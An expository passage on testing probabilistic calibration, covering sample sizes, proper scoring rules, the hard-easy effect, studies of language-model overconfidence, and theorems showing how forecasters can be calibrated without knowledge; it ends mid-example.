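The 1.645 comes from the 5% limit on failing calibrated people, and the 0.842 from the 80% chance of catching overconfident ones. *Sample sizes required*, from the US standards agency NIST, explains that formulas of this type replace the exact distribution with a bell curve. By exact calculation, the pass mark for 69 questions has to be 58, and the examiner then catches the overconfident respondent 75% of the time. Raising that to 80% takes a little under 80 questions. Smaller errors need many more, and it takes about 250 questions to tell 90% from 85%.

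Underconfidence at 90% is even harder to show with a short test. A calibrated respondent gets all 20 questions right 12% of the time, so even a perfect score doesn't show underconfidence at the 5% level. That would take 29 right answers in a row. An examiner who tests several groups also has to allow for the extra chances of failing by luck. With five groups, each tested at the 5% level, a calibrated respondent has a 23% chance of failing at least one.

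### Questions that stand or fall together

These figures are correct only if the claims are independent. *Being Rational and Being Wrong* (Dorst, 2023) gives an extreme example of claims that are not. An urn holds 60 coins with two heads and 40 with two tails. Someone is about to draw one coin and toss it ten times. You should give each toss a 60% chance of landing heads, but you already know you will look badly calibrated, because either all ten tosses will land heads or none will.

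An examiner who treated the ten tosses as independent questions would calculate the chance of ten heads as 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, and the chance of no heads as 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.01%. They would reject the respondent whatever happened, even though the reports were exactly right, because the ten tosses are really one question asked ten times. The calibration test would work normally if a new coin were drawn for every toss and put back afterwards.

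Weaker links between claims are less of a problem but still matter. Suppose the 20 claims at 90% come in two sets of ten, and each set is either all true or all false. A calibrated respondent gets 15 or fewer right 19% of the time, compared with 4.3% if the claims were independent. Questions about a single election night can be a little like this, because the same polling error may affect many results.

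To find out whether the respondent regards two claims as linked, the examiner can ask how likely both are to be true. The answer should be 0.6 for two tosses of Dorst's coin and 0.36 for two independent claims at 60% each.

### When one error is enough

An examiner learns almost nothing from a wrong answer given with 90% confidence, but a wrong answer given with 99.99% confidence can be decisive. In *Infinite Certainty*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, points out that anyone who claims 99.99% confidence is claiming that they could make 10,000 equally certain, independent statements and be wrong about once. He doubts that anyone could do this with statements like "53 is a prime number".

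A chat from July 2006, which appears in Peter de Blanc's blog post of the same name (*Infinite Certainty*, 2008), shows how such confidence can fail. De Blanc asked a friend how likely it was that 81,241 was prime, and the friend said "very". He then asked about 7, and the friend said it was prime with probability 1. De Blanc proposed that the friend pay him $100 if he ever found out that 7 was not prime. The friend agreed, and went on to accept the same deal for 11, 13, 17, 19, 23, 29, 31, 37, 41, 43 and 47. He sensibly refused it for 27, 33, 39 and 49. Then de Blanc offered 51, and eight seconds later the friend accepted. But 51 is 3 × 17. (The friend had turned down a bet on 81,241, which was wise, because it is 137 × 593.)

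He had accepted thirteen numbers and was wrong about one. The table shows how likely at least one error would be if his confidence had been justified.

| Confidence in each number | Chance of at least one error in 13 |
|---|---|
| 99% | 12% |
| 99.9% | 1.3% |
| 99.99% | 0.13% |
| 100% | 0 |

At the 5% level, one error is enough to reject a claim of 99.9% confidence in each of the 13 answers, but not a claim of 99%. The rejection holds even if the errors are linked, because the chance of at least one error is never more than the sum of the separate chances. At 99.99% confidence, that sum is 13 × 0.01% = 0.13%.

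It is less clear how confident the friend was. He got nothing in return, so in theory he should have accepted the deal only if he was completely certain. But at 99.99% confidence the deal would have cost him one cent on average, and he may have been willing to pay that to humour de Blanc. He also mentioned afterwards that he had been awake for a full day.

A reply on LessWrong, *Yes, Virginia, You Can Be 99.99% (Or More!) Certain*, argues that a careful person can be that sure that 53 is prime. Since 53 is less than 8², it must be prime unless 2, 3, 5 or 7 divides it, and none of them does. This is a good reason to trust a checked answer. The same check would have shown immediately that 51 is not prime, so the friend's mistake was to be that confident without checking.

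High confidence is much harder to confirm than to refute. An examiner would need to see about 30,000 answers without an error to rule out, at the 5% level, that a respondent's accuracy is below 99.99%. A false claim of certainty is also not always incoherent, since a coherent respondent can be certain that Strigli will win and see them lose.

### Scores that reward honest reports

Calibration doesn't measure how much the respondent knows, and theorems about long sequences show that even an ignorant forecaster can be well calibrated. Examiners often score each answer instead. For a single answer, the Brier score is (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the report and *y* is the truth, 1 or 0, so lower scores are better. A report of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the claim is true and 0.81 if it is false.

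This is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that a respondent gets the best expected score by stating their real probability. If that probability is *q*, the expected score from reporting *p* is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The respondent can change only the first term, which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. Someone who believes 0.7 therefore expects a score of 0.21 for reporting 0.7, 0.25 for reporting 0.5, and 0.30 for reporting 1. If the examiner didn't square the gap, the same person would expect 0.42 for an honest answer but only 0.30 for claiming certainty, so they would have a reason to exaggerate.

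The Brier score measures both calibration and how well the respondent separates true claims from false ones. For a group of claims that all received the report *p*, of which a share *t* were true, the average score is

(*p* − *t*)² + *t*(1 − *t*)

The first term is the calibration error. The second is small when nearly all or nearly none of the claims in the group are true, so a respondent who can sort claims into such groups gets a better score. Suppose three people forecast 100 matches, and the home team wins 50 of them. Beth and Carl divide the matches into the same two groups of 50, and the home team wins 40 in one group and 10 in the other.

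| Forecaster | Reports | Calibration error | Remaining uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.5 for every match | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Beth | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Carl | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

Carl's forecasts are far more useful than Ann's, even though he is overconfident and she is perfectly calibrated. Beth's are slightly better than Carl's because she knows as much as he does and isn't overconfident.

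A bad Brier score can mean that the questions were difficult. The examiner can allow for this by comparing the score with the one the respondent should expect from their own reports, which is the average of *p*(1 − *p*). Someone who says 90% every time should expect a score of 0.09, but if only 15 of their 20 claims are true, they score 0.21.

The Brier score is a poor way to judge extreme confidence, because the penalty for a wrong answer barely changes between 99% confidence (0.980) and 99.99% (0.9998). The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. For a wrong answer, the penalty is 4.6 at 99% confidence, 9.2 at 99.99%, and infinite at 100%.

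### How the choice of questions creates overconfidence

Dorst showed about 200 Americans random pairs of the 20 most populous US cities and asked which city in each pair had more people. On average, they were 80% confident and 68% right. He then separated the hard questions, on which fewer than 75% of answers were correct, from the easy ones. On the hard questions, people were 75% confident but only 45% right, which is worse than guessing. On the easy ones, they were 85% confident and 92% right.

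Psychologists call this pattern of overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones the *hard-easy effect*. Sorting the questions by how well people did on them would produce some of it even if everyone were perfectly rational. Suppose a calibrated respondent gives 80% to each of 100 answers, and 80 are right. If the examiner then separates the right answers from the wrong ones, the respondent will look overconfident on the 20 wrong answers and underconfident on the 80 right ones. Sorting by how well a whole group did distorts the results in the same way, though less, because misleading information often fools many people at once.

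Choosing surprising questions in advance causes a similar problem. Suppose that in 80% of city pairs, the city you have heard more about is the larger one. If that is all you know, you can reasonably pick the more familiar city and say 80%. A quiz-setter with 100 pairs might use all 20 exceptions, because they are more interesting, and only 20 of the ordinary pairs. You would then say 80% for every answer but get only half of them right. If the quiz-setter had told you how they chose the questions, you should have lowered your confidence, so this excuse works only for people who had no reason to suspect a trick.

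### When miscalibration is evidence of irrationality

A person is *overconfident*, in Dorst's sense, if they are more confident than their evidence justifies. A calibration test compares a person's confidence with the share of their answers that are right, so the examiner still has to infer how much confidence their evidence justified.

Dorst argues that the inference works if two conditions hold. First, before the test, the examiner should be willing to adopt whatever probabilities would be rational for the respondent, because the respondent knows at least as much about the questions. This condition fails if the examiner knows that the respondent learned geography from an outdated textbook. Second, if the examiner knew the probabilities that would be rational for the respondent, learning whether one answer was right shouldn't change the examiner's expectations about the others. This condition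 fails in the urn example.

When both conditions hold, miscalibration can be strong evidence. In Dorst's example, someone gives 80% to each of 50 answers. At first, the examiner considers every whole percentage from 60 to 99 equally likely to be the average confidence that the person's evidence justifies. So the examiner starts with a 37.5% probability that the justified average is below 75%, in which case Dorst counts the person as substantially overconfident. If 70% of the answers are right, that probability rises to 78%.

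But if the examiner also learns that the questions were misleading, so that even a rational person would be right ten percentage points less often than their stated confidence, the same result lowers the probability of substantial overconfidence to 22%. This is because a rational person who says 80% on that test would be right 70% of the time.

The overall share of right answers is a clue of this kind. The examiner learns it from the test, but the respondent couldn't have known it while answering. To measure its effect, Dorst imagines Bianca, who predicts tosses of biased coins. Each coin's chance of landing heads is between 50% and 100%, with every value equally likely, and Bianca can read it exactly from markings on the coin. She always predicts heads and states the coin's true chance, so nobody could do better.

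Over many tosses, Bianca is calibrated. Her average confidence is about 78% when she is right and 67% when she is wrong, because heads comes up more often on the heavily biased coins. If she happens to get only 60% right on some test, her average confidence on it will therefore be about

0.6 × 0.78 + 0.4 × 0.67 ≈ 0.74

More exact figures bring this to about 73%, as in Dorst's simulations. On a test where Bianca gets 90% right, it is about 77%. She shows the hard-easy effect although her probabilities are perfect, because she can tell when a test has many weakly biased coins but can't predict bad luck.

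Dorst therefore proposes that examiners compare people with a simulated rational respondent instead of with perfect calibration. Examiners would model how they chose the questions, then simulate how the rational respondent would do on tests with the same share of right answers. Dorst tried this on his own city questions. Real people's accuracy rose less steeply with confidence than a perfect Bianca's did, so they were not perfectly rational, but their results were closer to hers than to perfect calibration.

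Dorst got a much better fit by adding random errors to Bianca's reports, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. That is generous, since someone whose evidence supports 70% would often say 50% or 100%. He accepts that such people are rational only on average. Even this version rarely produced tests as hard as the real one. People got only 45% of the hard questions right, while only 183 of 8 million simulated tests had 51.5% or fewer right answers.

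A third version assumed that people's evidence about cities can mislead them on many pairs at once, and it fitted well with errors half as large. But Dorst thought of applying it only after seeing the results, and he warns readers to treat it cautiously. As with Molavi's imagined signals, an examiner can excuse a great deal by assuming as much misleading evidence as the results require. The experiment shows that the gap between 75% and 45% is weak evidence of irrationality by itself, but not that the participants were reasoning well.

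### Kahneman and Tversky's reply to the critics

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued in the early 1990s that overconfidence would disappear if researchers chose questions at random from a natural set, such as all pairs of large German cities. *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1996) replied that random selection is not enough to remove it. Studies with easy, randomly chosen questions had found no overconfidence, but studies with slightly harder ones had found a lot. People were also overconfident about recessions, medical diagnoses and bridge tournaments, where nobody had picked the questions to be tricky.

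Kahneman and Tversky also thought calibration was a fair standard in its own right. Most experimenters told participants to match their confidence to how often they expected to be right. A participant who said 90% and was right 75% of the time had therefore either expected too much or used the scale wrongly. Kahneman and Tversky compared this to a surgeon who tells a patient she is 99% confident of a complete recovery, when only 75% of the patients she tells this recover completely. The patient would have good reason to be upset, whatever explained the error. In *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, Gigerenzer (1996) objected that Kahneman and Tversky imposed "unnecessarily narrow norms of sound reasoning".

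A larger review, *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (2000), later supported Gigerenzer about the selection of questions. Juslin, Winman and Olsson collected results from tests that used general-knowledge questions with two possible answers. They counted a set of questions as representative only if the original researchers had defined a natural set of things, such as all the countries in the world, and drawn from it at random.

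| | Selected questions | Representative questions |
|---|---|---|
| Independent results | 95 | 35 |
| Average confidence | 73% | 73% |
| Share right | 64% | 72% |
| Overconfidence | 9 points | 1 point |

People were equally confident on selected and representative questions, but got fewer of the selected ones right. We would expect this if people judged their knowledge fairly well and researchers had picked questions on which that knowledge misled them. Difficulty explains only part of the difference in overconfidence. When Juslin and colleagues compared hard tests of each kind on which people got 65% of the questions right, overconfidence was 10 percentage points on the selected questions and 5 on the representative ones.

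Those remaining 5 points could support Kahneman and Tversky, but Juslin and colleagues point out that hard tests produce apparent overconfidence for purely statistical reasons. On a scale that starts at 50%, someone who is guessing can err only by reporting too high a probability. Overconfidence is also calculated as confidence minus accuracy, so an unlucky drop in accuracy increases it. In the 17 representative results from their laboratory, each 10-point drop in accuracy went with about 6 points more overconfidence. After they corrected for both problems, the increase was 2 points, which chance could explain. In *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, Merkle (2009) similarly found mathematically that all types of judges show this effect in almost all cases.

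The surgeon's patient needs reports they can rely on, so miscalibration matters to them even if the surgeon reasoned perfectly from misleading evidence. An examiner who wants to show that someone is irrational has to rule out explanations like misleading evidence, and results from selected general-knowledge questions can't do that.

### How well language models know their own limits

Language models also show the hard-easy effect. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. On average, the models were 88% confident and were right 79% of the time.

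One of their tests avoids some of the problems with general-knowledge questions. The model is given a person's sex and an age they have reached, and has to guess their age at death and estimate the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the actual age. Official life tables give the true probability, so luck can't lower the measured accuracy, and the model can see how hard each question is. On average, the models gave a 34% probability that their guess was within one year, when the true figure was 10%. For 20 years, they gave 81% when the true figure was 92%. Random errors, which pull reports towards the middle, could still explain part of these differences.

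The five models that reason before answering did much better on this test. Their average confidence was 54%, almost exactly their average chance of being right. The other six averaged 67% confidence, but their average chance of being right was 53%. A more capable model isn't necessarily better calibrated, though. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 frontier models and found that the most accurate one was not the best calibrated.

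In November 2026, *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) tested a much more capable model, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra. Khaitan and colleagues asked it to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics that studies curved spaces using differential equations. They told it to choose conjectures that it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving, and to give a probability for each. The model then spent about three weeks working on them. Khaitan and colleagues excluded 13, mostly because the conjecture was already settled or its wording was faulty.

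| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 53% | 5% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62% | 5% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72% | 18% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 83% | 38% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90% | 0% |

The model solved nine of the remaining 87 open problems, but its probabilities implied that it would solve about 54. Its Brier score was 0.351, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by saying 50% every time. If its probabilities had been calibrated, its expected score would have been about 0.22. The probabilities were still useful for choosing which problems to attempt. If you picked one solved and one unsolved problem at random, the solved one would have the higher probability about 71% of the time, counting ties as half.

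Khaitan and colleagues calculate that if the problems were independent and the probabilities correct, the chance of nine or fewer successes would be about one in 10²⁴. But the problems were not independent. One argument solved two of them and another solved three. More importantly, every report depended on how good the model was at research mathematics, and a respondent who misjudges that will be wrong about most of the list at once. The choice of problems may also have widened the gap between the reports and the results, because if the model's estimates contained random errors, it would tend to choose conjectures it had overrated.

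The result therefore shows that the model's probabilities were unreliable, but not that it broke any rule of Bayesian reasoning. A stronger test would show the model its results and then ask for new forecasts. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) did this with older models, offering each one nine coding jobs in a row, paying $1 for a success and charging $1 for a failure. The jobs were chosen so that each model could do about half of them, and the models saw the results of the jobs they accepted. By the ninth job, some models had become less confident, and the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 earned much more by turning down more work. But every model still put its chance of success above 50%, on average. A Bayesian that started out very confident in its coding could have done the same, because eight results are too few to overturn a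 strong prior.

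## How an ignorant respondent can pass a calibration test

Suppose it rains on every odd-numbered day and never on an even-numbered one. One forecaster says 100% before each odd day and 0% before each even day. Another says 50% every day. Both are calibrated, because it rains on all of the 100% days, none of the 0% days and half of the 50% days, but only the first can tell which days will be wet. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2023) uses this example. *Calibration*, a survey by Foster and Vohra (2011), adds a third forecaster, who says 90% before wet days and 10% before dry ones and so, like Carl in the earlier example, is useful but miscalibrated.

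The examiner could check odd and even days separately, and the 50% forecaster would then fail. But suppose the weather instead alternates between two dry days and two wet days. It then rains on half of the odd days and half of the even days, so the forecaster passes both checks by saying 50%. The examiner could catch the forecaster by checking only days that follow two dry ones, when it always rains. But with a different weather pattern, the forecaster could pass that check too.

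### Why a Bayesian expects to pass

*The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) proves that a Bayesian is certain that they will pass every check of this kind in the long run. In Dawid's set-up, the respondent reports a probability for each day's event and learns the outcome before the next report. The examiner counts only some of the days, using any rule that selects a day before its outcome is known, such as "days with a report near 30%" or "days after two dry ones". Dawid proved that a Bayesian gives probability 1 to the claim that, if the rule selects infinitely many days, the gap between the average report on those days and the share of them on which the event happens will shrink to 0.

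A day's error is the truth (1 or 0) minus the report. By the respondent's own probabilities, each error has an expected value of 0 given everything known beforehand, so the running total of the errors is a martingale and errors on different days are uncorrelated. Each error has a variance of at most 1/4, so the average error after *n* selected days has a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√*n*), which is 0.05 after 100 days and 0.005 after 10,000.

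This makes a large average error unlikely on any particular late date, but Dawid needs to show that it disappears for good. He divides the first selected error by 1, the second by 2, the third by 3, and so on, then adds them up. The variance of this sum never exceeds

1/4 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + ...) = π²/24 ≈ 0.41

A martingale with bounded variance converges to a finite value with probability 1. Kronecker's lemma then implies that the plain average of the errors goes to 0.

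Dawid thought his theorem was bad news for the Bayesian ideal. Suppose a forecaster names a temperature each day that the next day's maximum is equally likely to be above or below. By the forecaster's own probabilities, the results are like independent tosses of a fair coin. If the maximum turns out higher on 80 of the first 100 days, the forecaster had given that outcome a probability of less than one in a billion. Yet a coherent forecaster must remain certain of being calibrated in the long run, whatever the record so far.

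A Bayesian forecaster can't fix the problem by adjusting the reports, either. If the forecaster's 30% forecasts have come true 20% of the time, the next 30% forecast already takes that record into account, so changing it to 20% would give the same event two probabilities. Dawid concluded that people should treat their own probabilities as tentative and replace them when the record is bad enough, even though this is incoherent.

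The statistician Joseph Kadane, whose comment appeared with Dawid's paper, didn't find the theorem unreasonable, because no finite record determines what happens in the infinite long run. In principle, a Bayesian has also already decided how to respond to every possible record, so a bad record gives them no new reason to change the plan. Kadane added that no human could make such a plan.

A Bayesian can still learn from failure. For example, someone who starts out thinking that every possible frequency of rain is equally likely will give a probability of 81/102, or 0.79, after 80 wet days in 100. But a Bayesian can't give claims a probability of 30% while expecting only 20% of them to be true. An examiner who tells the respondent each answer before the next question could therefore ask, "Of the next hundred claims you give 30%, how many do you expect to be true?" A Bayesian who is sure of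 giving 30% to a hundred more claims must say 30. A respondent who says 25 out of modesty isn't a Bayesian, though many people would find that answer more sensible.

### Whether calibration is rare

The philosopher Gordon Belot, in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* (2013), argued that this certainty is arrogant. He used a very weak standard, which requires only that a forecaster's average error go to 0 separately on days with a forecast below 50% and on days with a forecast of 50% or more. He proved that, for any forecasting system, the set of weather sequences on which it meets even this standard is *meagre*, a topologist's term for negligible.

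His proof imagines two players who take turns adding days to a record of snow. One player, who wants the forecaster to fail, makes it snow exactly when the forecast is below 50%, and continues until the average error in one of the two groups is at least 0.25 in size. She can do this however the record began, because every day she adds has an error of at least 0.5. She repeats this on every turn, so the two averages never both converge to zero. Belot objects that Bayesians are certain they will succeed, even though success is rare among the possible records.

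The main reply is that "rare" in this sense doesn't mean improbable. On every turn, a player in the same game could add heads to a record of coin tosses until 75% of them were heads. The sequences in which the share of heads settles at one half are therefore meagre too, but we should still expect a fair coin to land heads about half the time. Dawid had given a similar answer when the statistician Mark Schervish showed that some sequences defeat every forecasting method a computer could carry out. Every Bayesian whose method a computer could carry out, Dawid pointed out, gives those sequences a total probability of 0. Dawid's reply is weaker than the one about coins because it relies on the Bayesians' own probabilities, which Belot questions.

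### Questions that defeat every predictable respondent

An examiner can create one of these bad sequences by asking, again and again, "Will you answer this question with less than 50%?"

| Report | Right answer | Distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Yes | 0.8 |
| 0.49 | Yes | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | No | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | No | 0.9 |

Every report below 50% comes true, and no other report ever does. Whatever the respondent says, the calibration error is at least 0.5.

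Even a Bayesian can't make a report that matches the belief they will have when they make it. They may be unsure about the answer while deciding what to say, but if they settle on 0.5, they know that the answer is "no". If the examiner then asks whether the last report was below 50%, the respondent can answer correctly with certainty, and all their beliefs can be coherent.

The examiner doesn't have to mention the report in the question. They could ask, "Will I raise my hand?" and decide after hearing the answer. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2022) calls forecasts "leaky" when they become public before the person they concern decides what to do. If the respondent is a predictable program, the examiner can use ordinary factual questions. They run a copy first, then keep only the true claims that the copy puts below 50% and the false claims that it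 puts at 50% or more.

Dawid had asked whether a coherent forecaster could be calibrated on every possible sequence, and David Oakes proved in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (1985) that none could. He let the chance of rain depend on the forecast. If the forecast is 0.5 or less, the chance of rain is the forecast plus 0.5. Otherwise, it is 1 minus the forecast. The chance therefore never equals the forecast. It rains on about 80% of the days with a forecast of 0.3, and on about 30% of the days with a forecast of 0.7. The self-referring question works the same way, with chances of 1 and 0.

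Failing such questions is not evidence that a respondent isn't a Bayesian, because every predictable respondent fails them. Failing also doesn't contradict Dawid's theorem, because the sequences on which a Bayesian fails can occur even though the Bayesian gives them probability 0.

Some questions about a respondent's own report have a good answer. Suppose a forecast that Strigli will win makes the players complacent, so that their chance of winning is 0.8 minus half of the forecast. A forecast of 0.53 is correct, because 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.53 is also about 0.53. If the chance changes smoothly with the report, some report always matches it. No report matches under Oakes's rule, because the chance jumps at 0.5.

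How the examiner groups the reports also matters. Suppose the respondent alternates between 0.49 and 0.5 when answering the self-referring question. The right answer then alternates between "yes" and "no". An examiner who groups all reports between 0.45 and 0.55 will find that the right answer was "yes" half the time, and will judge the respondent well calibrated. *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2021) proves that a respondent can always be calibrated if the examiner combines nearby reports smoothly rather than sorting them into groups, even if everyone hears each report before the outcome is decided.

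### Becoming calibrated without knowing anything

A respondent can pass the stricter test, which treats every report separately, by picking reports partly at random. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) showed that a respondent who does this can be calibrated on any sequence of answers. *Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022) reports that several journals rejected the 1998 paper without review because the result "cannot be true".

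An opponent may choose the answers and know the respondent's method and everything that has happened so far, but must fix each answer before the respondent draws the next report. Randomising therefore doesn't protect the respondent against "Will you answer this with less than 50%?", because the right answer depends on the number drawn.

Foster and Hart's 2021 paper gives a very simple method:

1. Allow only the reports 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. For each one, keep track of its gap, which is the number of times it has come true minus the number of times it should have. If 0.4 has come true 6 times out of 10, its gap is 6 − 4 = 2.
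2. If any report has a gap of 0, including one that you have never used, choose it.
3. Otherwise, find two neighbouring reports where the lower has a positive gap and the higher has a negative one. There is always such a pair, because the gap at 0 can't be negative and the gap at 1 can't be positive.
4. Choose between the two at random, giving the one with the smaller gap a proportionally higher chance.

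Suppose 0.4 has a gap of 2, and its neighbour 0.5 has a gap of −1. The respondent says 0.4 with probability 1/3 and 0.5 with probability 2/3.

| Report drawn | New gap if the answer is yes | New gap if the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Average change in the sum of squared gaps | 0.42 | 0.35 |

A "yes" makes the gap at 0.4 worse and the gap at 0.5 better, and a "no" does the opposite. The probabilities balance these effects, so the opponent gains almost nothing by choosing one answer over the other. If the respondent instead said 0.5 every time and the answer was always "yes", the gap would grow by 0.5 per question and its square would grow by more each time. A slight variant of the method, which uses average errors instead of gaps, keeps the long-run calibration error to at most half a step, or 0.05 here.

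*A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* (Foster, 1999) gives an earlier method in which the respondent also randomises only between neighbouring reports, so chance affects little more than the last digit of the reported probability.

The respondent doesn't have to read the questions to use this method, which Foster and Hart call "backcasting" because it corrects the past record rather than predicting anything. The respondent must learn each answer before making the next report, so an examiner can block the method by withholding the answers until the end. An ignorant respondent could still say 50% every time, but would then be calibrated only if about half of the answers were "yes".

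### How many questions it takes

Hart's proof also shows how quickly this works. It starts with a respondent who knows the true probability of each answer and rounds it to the nearest of *N* evenly spaced reports. Rounding adds at most 1/(2*N*) to the average calibration error, and after *T* questions luck adds at most ½√(*N*/*T*) in expectation. With ten possible reports and 1,000 questions, each bound is 0.05, so the expected error is at most 0.10.

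The mathematician John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem, which implies that if a player in a finite game could do this well against any random strategy of the opponent's after learning what it was, then the player has a random strategy that does equally well without that information. So an ignorant respondent can guarantee an expected error of 0.10 after 1,000 questions, or 0.01 after a million.

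Researchers usually state the total error, which is the average multiplied by *T*. Hart's figures correspond to a total that grows in proportion to T^(2/3), and nobody improved on this rate for more than two decades. In *Improved bounds for calibration via stronger sign preservation games*, Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues (2024) found a way to improve it by linking the problem to a game with plus and minus signs, and they later proved that a slightly lower power is possible. Part of the idea is that a respondent can cover up old errors. If the events they gave a 40% chance have happened too rarely, they can say 40% about an event that is more likely to happen.

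*Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (Zhang, 2026) gives a version that a computer can run efficiently. *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* (Dai and Fishelson, October 2026) gives the first explicit power below 2/3, about 0.66294. Dagan and colleagues had also proved that no method can guarantee a power below 0.54389. Ignoring constant factors, the new bound on the average error after a million questions is 0.0095, compared with 0.01 for the old one, and no method could guarantee less than about 0.002.

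The rates are better if the examiner is less strict. *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (Ji and Gu, November 2026) proves that the best total error grows in proportion to √*T* when the measure combines nearby reports smoothly. If the examiner tolerates a fixed amount of error, the average excess over that amount can shrink in proportion to 1/√*T*. *Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022) proves that this is the best possible rate in general.

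### Other tests that ignorance can pass

In 2003 the economist Alvaro Sandroni extended the problem to a huge range of tests. His theorem, which Foster and Vohra's survey explains, applies when the test meets these conditions:

- It gives a verdict after a fixed number of questions, using only the reports and the right answers.
- It passes a true expert with a high probability, such as 95%, whatever the true probabilities are. A true expert is someone who always reports the actual probability of the next answer, given the answers so far.
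- The respondent knows the test, learns each answer before the next question, and may randomise.

Sandroni proved that some method that requires no knowledge of the subject then passes with a probability of at least 95% for every sequence of answers.

An ignorant respondent can pass a test of up to four questions by saying 50% every time. If the answers came from tosses of a fair coin, an expert would also say 50% every time, and each of the 16 possible sequences of four answers would have a probability of 6.25%. A test that failed this respondent on even one sequence would therefore fail the expert more than 5% of the time. With five questions, each sequence has a probability of 3.1%, so the test can fail the respondent on one of them. Longer tests require the minimax argument again. A respondent who knew how the opponent was choosing the answers could pass by reporting the true probabilities,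 so some random strategy passes without that knowledge.

Keeping the test secret isn't enough to stop the theorem from applying. The respondent can treat an unknown test as a random choice from a list of known ones, and if true experts pass every test on the list, they also pass one chosen at random.

Some tests avoid this problem by dropping a condition. Eddie Dekel and Yossi Feinberg proposed one that examines the respondent's whole method, including what they would have reported if earlier answers had been different. Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni found a test that fails any ignorant respondent after a finite time but never declares a final pass. Failing them can take extremely long, and the test also uses such hypothetical reports. When Olszewski and Sandroni allowed only tests that use the actual reports, an ignorant respondent could pass again.

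Sandroni's theorem guarantees that a passing strategy exists, but not that anyone could carry it out in time. Lance Fortnow and Vohra used this limit to design a test in which the sequence of answers spells out a large number, followed by its factors. The examiner can check the factors by multiplying them, but a respondent who doesn't already know them would have to work them out, and there is no known fast way to do this on an ordinary computer.

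The examiner can also stop guaranteeing that every true expert will pass. Nabil Al-Najjar and colleagues assume that the world is regular enough for an expert to learn its long-run frequencies. In their test, the respondent names a date by which they will have learned enough to predict these frequencies sharply, and the examiner then tests the predictions. This exposes ignorant respondents, but it could also fail an expert on a process that never becomes predictable.

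### Scoring accuracy and comparing respondents

Foster and Hart recommend testing expertise with the Brier score. In the alternating weather, the forecaster who says 100% and 0% scores 0, and the one who says 50% scores 0.25. But a bad score can also mean that the questions were hard, so an examiner who doesn't know how predictable the events are needs another respondent for comparison.

An examiner can compare two respondents by dividing the probability that one gave to the whole record by the probability that the other gave to it. After six days of alternating weather, a forecaster who said 90% before wet days and 10% before dry ones gave the record a probability of 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53. The forecaster who said 50% every day gave it 0.5⁶ ≈ 0.016, 34 times less. If one respondent reports the true probabilities, the other has at most a 5% chance, whatever method they use, of ever giving the record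 a probability at least 20 times higher. The examiner can therefore reject, at the 5% level, the claim that the 50% forecaster is the one who knows the true probabilities. Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein developed a similar test.

Feinberg and Colin Stewart suggested checking each respondent's calibration separately for each probability that a rival reports. On the days when the rival says 90%, the event that the 50% forecaster is predicting happens every time, which reveals the ignorance that the ordinary test missed. These comparisons work if one of the respondents knows the truth. Olszewski and Sandroni showed that if none does, they can all produce false forecasts that pass.

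A comparison can also be unfair to someone who knows a lot but uses the scale badly. A forecaster who says 75% before every wet day and 25% before every dry one has a Brier score of 0.0625, all of it from poor calibration. The examiner can correct the reports by replacing each one with how often it rained on earlier days with the same report. Here 75% becomes 100% and 25% becomes 0%, so the average score approaches 0. Foster and Hart call this "calibeating". They prove that, in the long run, the correction lowers any forecaster's Brier score by at least the part due to poor calibration.

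However, a respondent who hears a rival's report first can use the same trick to match or beat the rival without knowing anything. The examiner should therefore collect the reports separately, and should also choose the scoring rule in advance. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) shows that a forecaster can calibeat another under the Brier score but fail to do so under a different proper scoring rule.

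### Calibration measures that reward honesty

Calibration scores can also tempt an expert to lie. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) gives an example, which we can work through with 300 questions. The first 100 are about tosses of a fair coin, the next 100 are certain to have the answer "no", and the last 100 are certain to have the answer "yes".

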